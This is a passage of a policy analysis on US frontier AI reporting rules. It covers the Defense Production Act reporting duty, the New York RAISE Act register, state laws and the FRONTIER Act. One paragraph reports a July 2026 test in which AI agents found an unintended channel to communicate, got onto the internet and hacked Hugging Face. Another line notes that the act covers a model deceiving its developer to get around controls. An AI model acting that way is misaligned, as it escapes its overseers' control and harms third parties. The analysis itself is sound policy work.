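The rule would have given officials earlier warning than the 2024 registry design, and it covered models a company kept for its own staff. It was weaker against foreign developers with no American presence, since their customers had nothing to check. BIS could have kept asking questions without delaying training or sales.

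### Whether the Act allowed it

Opposition to the order began within days. On 3 November 2023, a group of academics, investors and heads of AI start-ups published an open letter to the administration. According to *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2024), they feared that the order would stifle innovation and asked to discuss rules that would leave room for open-source AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz organised the letter. The Press Herald reported that the signatories included the chief executive of the software company Replit and Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic did not speak for most of the industry.

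Few start-ups could have reached 10^26 operations, so the reporting duty itself posed little threat to them. They had more reason to worry about later changes, because the definition started at tens of billions of parameters and the Secretary of Commerce could revise the compute threshold. Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024) reported another complaint, that the compute threshold was too hard to enforce.

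The order also told the department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. NetChoice (2024), an internet trade association, objected to the resulting proposal in April 2024, warning of a "chilling effect" and saying "We do not need an 'FDA for AI.'" NetChoice was using an argument against licensing to oppose a reporting duty. The FDA decides which medicines may be sold, but neither reporting scheme let officials decide which models could be sold.

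The more serious objection was legal. Chilson (2024), of the Abundance Institute, testified to the House of Representatives in March 2024 that the order imposed new burdens without authority from Congress. Mehra (2025) made the full case in *Executive Orders on AI*, written for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. She argued that section 705 covers only information needed to administer the Defense Production Act, whose purpose is to secure goods and services for national defence. Presidents had used the Act to address real or foreseeable shortages of weapons, energy and vaccines, but AI was not in short supply. She thought officials would use the reports mainly to design future regulation. A court might therefore apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges look for clear words from Congress before letting an agency claim a power of great economic or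 political importance.

Part of this argument does not apply to section 4.2. The aims Mehra quotes, such as labelling AI-generated content and preventing discrimination, come from the order's opening sections. Section 4.2 has its own purpose, stated in the Act's terms: to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence. In its notice, BIS also gave a military reason. Makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and cyber-defences were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know how many companies could supply suitable models and how reliable and secure those models were. It might then decide to stimulate their development, which is the kind of action the Act is for.

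Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, defended the rule by citing the wording of the Act. The Act does not require a survey to end, and it defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties had used it well outside the arms industry, for instance to supply California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. Bullock acknowledged that President George H. W. Bush had objected in 1992 to collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime. But Congress amended the section in 2003 to include industry studies, which answers much of Bush's objection. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, also argued that the Act's application to AI "can be substantial".

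Section 705 requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they begin, and to make sure that no government agency already has adequate data. A challenge would have had its best chance here, because a permanent duty to answer questions on subjects that "may not be limited to" a list fits this condition less well than a single survey, which meets it easily. Even so, Mehra accepted that a president could probably make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. She and Bullock disagreed about how far compulsory reporting could go.

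### The comments on the rule

The companies most likely to file did not oppose the duty itself. According to Bullock, Anthropic wanted reports twice a year, more time to answer, clearer definitions and secure handling. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure that safe and effective AI remained available.

Their trade associations focused on the workload. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, said quarterly reports would be a significant burden. CCIA supported the rule's aims but wanted reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports, because each one would need engineers, testers, lawyers and business forecasters. CCIA and the Chamber both thought the bureau had underestimated the work. The Chamber read the bureau's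 figures as a maximum of 333 hours per company, but that is the average if all 15 companies file, and the average rises if fewer do.

The objection is still weak, because 333 hours is about eight weeks of one person's time, and two full-time employees could handle the work even if the true figure were ten times higher. The Center for AI Policy, which favoured the rule, called the costs minimal compared with those of developing large models and supported quarterly reports in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024).

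The complaints about security had more substance. BIS proposed that companies email their notifications, even though these might reveal the plans of every leading American laboratory. CCIA asked for a safer method, and the Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. CCIA and the Chamber also wanted the rule to expressly exempt the reports from freedom-of-information requests.

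In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to basing the threshold on compute. The Center for AI Policy accepted compute as an interim measure that should change over time.

Other supporters, including Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, recommended stronger requirements. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called the rule a promising first step. It recommended that companies report unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week, since much can happen between quarterly reports. It also recommended that they submit raw red-team data, including unusual results hidden by averages, and describe the testers' expertise and conflicts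 of interest.

Chaudhry also proposed two ways of checking what companies reported. Employees would have a confidential line to BIS, and a national registry would record large collections of advanced chips. Chip makers would report big sales and data centres would report the chips they held, so that officials could compare both with the developers' filings. A registry of hardware is in some ways more practical than one of models, because chips are hard to copy. But it needs constant updating as chips change hands, and it becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

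### Revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, listed in the Digital Policy Alert database as "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". Executive Order 14179 followed on 23 January. It required White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and identify anything that might obstruct American "global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures, or propose doing so, and grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime.

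No publicly known model had passed 10^26 operations by then. In September 2024 BIS judged that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and the first model that Epoch AI places above it, Grok-3, came out in February 2025. But the duty also covered plans, and Grok-3 was probably in preparation while the order still applied.

BIS had not finalised the rule when the order was revoked. In September 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) still showed it on the bureau's agenda, under "Final Rule Stage". The listing is weak evidence that BIS planned to adopt the rule, since an agency can leave a dormant proposal on its agenda. There is no public account of how companies answered the January 2024 survey or what the department did with the information. The answers remained confidential after the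 revocation because the Defense Production Act protects them.

The executive order allowed a fast start, with a survey out 88 days after Biden signed it, but his successor could end the duty by signing another order. A final rule would have been harder to remove. Executive Order 14179 provided for exemptions because agencies might be unable to rescind some measures at once. The bureau took more than seven months after the survey to propose a rule, which left little time to finish it before the change of president. Bullock had warned in October 2024 that a new administration might scrap the rule, and both he and the Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to authorise the reporting explicitly.

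Trump's revocation left in place section 705 and the 2012 order delegating its use to the Commerce Department, so a later president could send a similar survey without new legislation. The Act needs periodic renewal, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (August 2026) gave 30 September 2026 as the expiry date for most of its powers. It also described a bill to extend them to 2031, which a House committee had approved by 41 votes to none. Section 705 is worded to last two years longer than the rest of the Act, so even without an extension a president could arguably use it until September 2028.

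## State registration and new federal bills since 2025

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires the largest AI companies to register with the state by 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025. On 27 March 2026, she signed amendments she had negotiated with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The registration portal opened on 10 November, according to *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (SUNY, 2026), a press release from Hochul's office.

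The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) runs the register. It is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. DIGIT is still small, and Governor Hochul named its first full-time employee, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

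### Who must register and what they file

The statute requires only large frontier developers to register. In the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started a training run intended to exceed that figure. A frontier developer is large if its revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

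The compute total includes any fine-tuning a developer applies to an earlier model. A company that trains someone else's model past 10^26 operations therefore becomes a frontier developer, though it registers only if it also passes the revenue test. The federal rule proposed in 2024 was less clear on this point.

Section 1428, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires a short filing. A company gives its names, its main address, its New York offices and three contacts who can answer official questions. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, or did in the past five years. If the company or its parent is publicly traded, the threshold is 50 per cent, so many such companies will have few owners to list. Companies renew the filing every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a frontier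 model is transferred.

New York is therefore registering developers rather than models. The statute does not require a company's filing to list its models or give their size, training data or capabilities, which were the core of the 2023 proposal. DIGIT might be able to add such questions, since the filing must contain "all the information required by the office". That phrase is as open-ended as "known capabilities" was in 2023, and the statute sets no deadline for DIGIT to accept a filing. But the statute gives DIGIT no express power to reject a filing on safety grounds, and a company needs only to keep a current statement on file and pay its share of the office's costs.

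Registrants pay all of those costs in "pro rata shares". The section does not specify whether the shares are equal or based on a measure such as revenue. With only a handful of companies on the register, the difference could matter to the smaller ones.

The duty to register begins at development, earlier than in the 2024 registry design. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amending bill, limits the law to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. If a company trained a model in Texas and used it only in California, the law would not apply to that model. If staff in a Manhattan office used the same model, it would arguably be operating in the state. The bill also exempts academic research at New York universities and Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium.

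### What happens to an unregistered developer

Section 1428 prohibits a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current filing. The developer's customers do not have to check the register, and nothing in the section makes it unlawful for them to use an unregistered developer's model. Although one subdivision sets penalties for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a filing, the penalties apply where the section requires a filing, and only large frontier developers must file. The statute does not define "large frontier model".

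After a hearing, DIGIT can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false filing, plus any unpaid share of costs. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, or about 0.07 per cent of the lowest revenue at which a company must file.

The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) lets the attorney general seek much larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own safety framework. A registration statement is arguably a required document, so these penalties may apply to it too. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes a simpler division, in which DIGIT penalises disclosure and payment failures and the attorney general sues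 over specified violations such as missing reports.

On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit for this work. She could perhaps also ask a court for an injunction, because New York law gives her a general power to act against businesses that persistently break the law. But neither she nor DIGIT has a power like the off-switch in Hadfield's 2026 paper. This matters most for foreign developers, because a company with no American office can ignore a fine of $1,000 a day while its New York customers keep using its model.

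### Reports, publication and secrecy

The safety duties in the act are separate from the register, and some apply to frontier developers too small to register.

| Duty under the RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Other frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Register and pay a share of DIGIT's costs | Yes | No |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes | No |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Yes, including summaries of risk assessments | Yes, basic facts only |
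| Report a critical safety incident within 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Send DIGIT summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | No |
| Penalties that the attorney general can seek under the act | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None |

The last row is odd. A smaller developer must report an incident, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

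Developers' published reports will contain more about individual models than DIGIT's register. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires developers to publish each model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Neither the reports nor the register must include training compute, parameter count or the source of the training data, which are among the facts that Hadfield and her colleagues most wanted governments to have.

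The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from the state's freedom-of-information law, although the clause on the assessments cites the wrong section. From 2028 DIGIT must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymised totals. With so few companies involved, it may be hard to describe an incident usefully without revealing which company had it. The argument for secrecy is that companies will be franker and that a description of a security failure can help the next attacker. That argument supports a delay better than a permanent exemption. The list of registered companies will be public, but two days after the portal opened, Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) noted that the state had not named any registrants.

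The act also defines an incident narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The only other kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

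A July 2026 incident shows how hard this could be to apply. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, most of them running an unreleased research model. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, gained access to the internet together and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody died, and the damage was far less than a billion dollars. If the act had been in force, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if the agents had deceived the company and shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either side of that question. The quarterly summaries might have revealed the risk, but only as far as OpenAI had assessed it.

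### California, Illinois and a shared channel

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The Californian law uses thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in revenue. Large developers must publish safety frameworks. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. The law does not create a register. New York's amendments to its RAISE Act replaced a compute-based test for large developers with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

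*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, describes the laws of all three states as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It does not list registration among these common features. The report endorses compulsory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. California may go further, as Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials in September 2026 to speed up a system of independent safety audits, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

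Three states with separate confidential files could each miss a pattern that would be obvious from all the files together. Narayan proposes that New York share its reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, which is easier because DIGIT belongs to a financial regulator. This would require no new legislation, since the RAISE Act lets DIGIT share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies at its discretion. However, New York can exempt a report only from its own records law. Another state's law would govern the copy held there, so DIGIT would need some assurance of confidentiality before sending anything sensitive. Even then, the states would be pooling reports about risks and accidents, and would still have no common record of which models exist.

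### Regulating the developer instead of the model

New York's choice to register companies fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating large developers. They suggested using a measure such as spending on AI research and development to decide which companies are covered. Many of the risks they had in mind, including theft of a laboratory's secrets and careless use of models inside the company, come from how the whole organisation behaves. Training compute also becomes a poorer guide to ability as developers improve models after initial training, for instance by letting them reason for longer before answering.

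A register of companies is easier to maintain than a register of models, because developers release new versions every few months, while the list of firms able to pay for frontier training changes slowly. If the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP grows as Epoch AI expects, a register of models would also fill up with ordinary products. New York's revenue test will keep its register short, but the duties to publish and report will apply to more and more smaller developers unless lawmakers raise the compute threshold. DIGIT's annual report must include any changes to the law that the office recommends.

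Revenue is a questionable measure of which companies are at the frontier. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell could train a model far above 10^26 operations and never have to register. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover that laboratory, but neither test would cover a small group that finds a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model. A list of companies also does not give each model the fixed identity that Guha and colleagues wanted for tracing accidents, or help a buyer find out whether a particular model has been through any checks.

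The European Union's rules still focus on models. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The provider may contest this presumption. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, and their providers must evaluate and secure them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These rules are closer to the Carnegie registry than New York's law is, but they add safety duties, and their lower threshold would include the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. China's register goes further still, because it requires large models to be approved, which amounts to licensing them.

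### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It was originally part of a broader draft they circulated in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows the bill with two House committees, with no action since its introduction.

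The bill would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Developers could meet these requirements without waiting for a government permit. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Obernolte's office, that the bill would cover only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, and that coverage would depend on substantial investment in AI research and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested this kind of trigger.

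If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the bill would also let the responsible cabinet secretary issue an emergency order restricting it until the risk has passed. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, explains that the developer could seek a fast hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. Violating an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

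Hadfield's off-switch lacks these safeguards. The emergency order would also be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, so nobody could use a slow review of paperwork as a substitute. The government would lose the ready-made link to customers that a compulsory check of the register provides.

### Federal attempts to override state law

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and creates a task force to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with that policy in court. A president cannot cancel a state statute by order, so the task force has to persuade a judge that federal law or the Constitution already overrides it. New York's act therefore stands unless a court or Congress displaces it. StateScoop's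 description of the order as banning states from enforcing their AI laws overstates its effect.

The administration mainly objects to inconsistency between state laws. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions". On frontier safety, at least, there is little apparent conflict. A company that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour limit will also meet California's 15-day limit, and a single safety framework can largely serve both states. DIGIT may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, as long as it receives copies. The administration's objection would be stronger against registration if many states followed New York, each with its own form, renewal date and charge for running costs.

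Industry responded fairly warmly to the final law. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York City technology companies, called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". OpenAI and Anthropic also welcomed the law, while continuing to ask for a national one.

A federal statute could override New York's. According to Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from "imposing new substantive obligations" on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier AI. State lawmakers had urged Congress in June to reject the broader draft because it would override their laws, and James had joined attorneys general of both parties in opposing limits on state AI safeguards. The RAISE Act's safety framework would be an obvious target for a pre-emption claim. The register is less exposed because a list of names, owners and contacts imposes hardly any substantive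 obligation. If Congress took over the safety rules and left the register alone, New York would still know which companies were building frontier models but could do little with the information.
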